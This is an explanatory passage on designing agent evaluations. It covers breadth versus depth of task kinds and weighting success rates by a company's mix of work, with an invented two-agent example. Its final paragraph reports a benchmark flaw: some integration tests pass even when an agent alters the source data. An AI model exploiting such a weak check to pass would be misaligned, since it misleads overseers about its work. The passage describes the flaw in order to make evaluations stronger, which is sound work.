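| 16 | 25 | 10.0 points |

The overall average is about equally precise in all three cases, but as the number of kinds grows, it is less useful for judging performance on any one of them. With 16 kinds, an agent could be much worse than its rival at one of them without the evaluator noticing. Depth is better for improving an agent at a known job, while breadth is better for finding where it fails. A practical compromise is to start with a few tasks of many kinds, then run more tasks of the kinds that matter and gave surprising results.

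### Building a small set for one purpose

The best starting point is a record of the work the agent would do. Suppose a company wants an agent for its online shop, and its records show that 60% of requests concern orders and products, 30% concern software bugs, and 10% are vague and need a conversation. WebArena's shop administration site is a reasonable match for the first kind, and recent GitHub issues in the company's programming language are a reasonable match for the second. The company would have to write its own tasks for the third kind and have an employee answer the agent's questions.

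The shares can then serve as weights. Here are invented success rates for two agents, in per cent:

| Kind of work | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and products | 0.6 | 80 | 55 |
| Software bugs | 0.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Vague requests | 0.1 | 20 | 45 |
| Simple average | | 50 | 58 |
| Weighted average | | 65 | 60 |

Agent B has the better simple average, but agent A scores higher when tasks are weighted by this company's mix of work. With 400 episodes per agent, divided according to the weights, A's 5-point lead has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the company should test more before deciding. If mistakes with orders cost far more than other failures, the weights should reflect that too.

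Before including an environment, the company should check how much of the work it covers. Hua and colleagues recommend recording four things: the activity, the agent's working conditions, the required output, and what the grader checks. They illustrate the last two with a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, in which the agent writes a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and saves a non-empty file, but none compares the file with the original list. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the benchmark's 25 public integration tasks, an agent could change the source data and still pass. The company would need to add such a comparison before using these tasks to judge whether an agent can be trusted with customer records.
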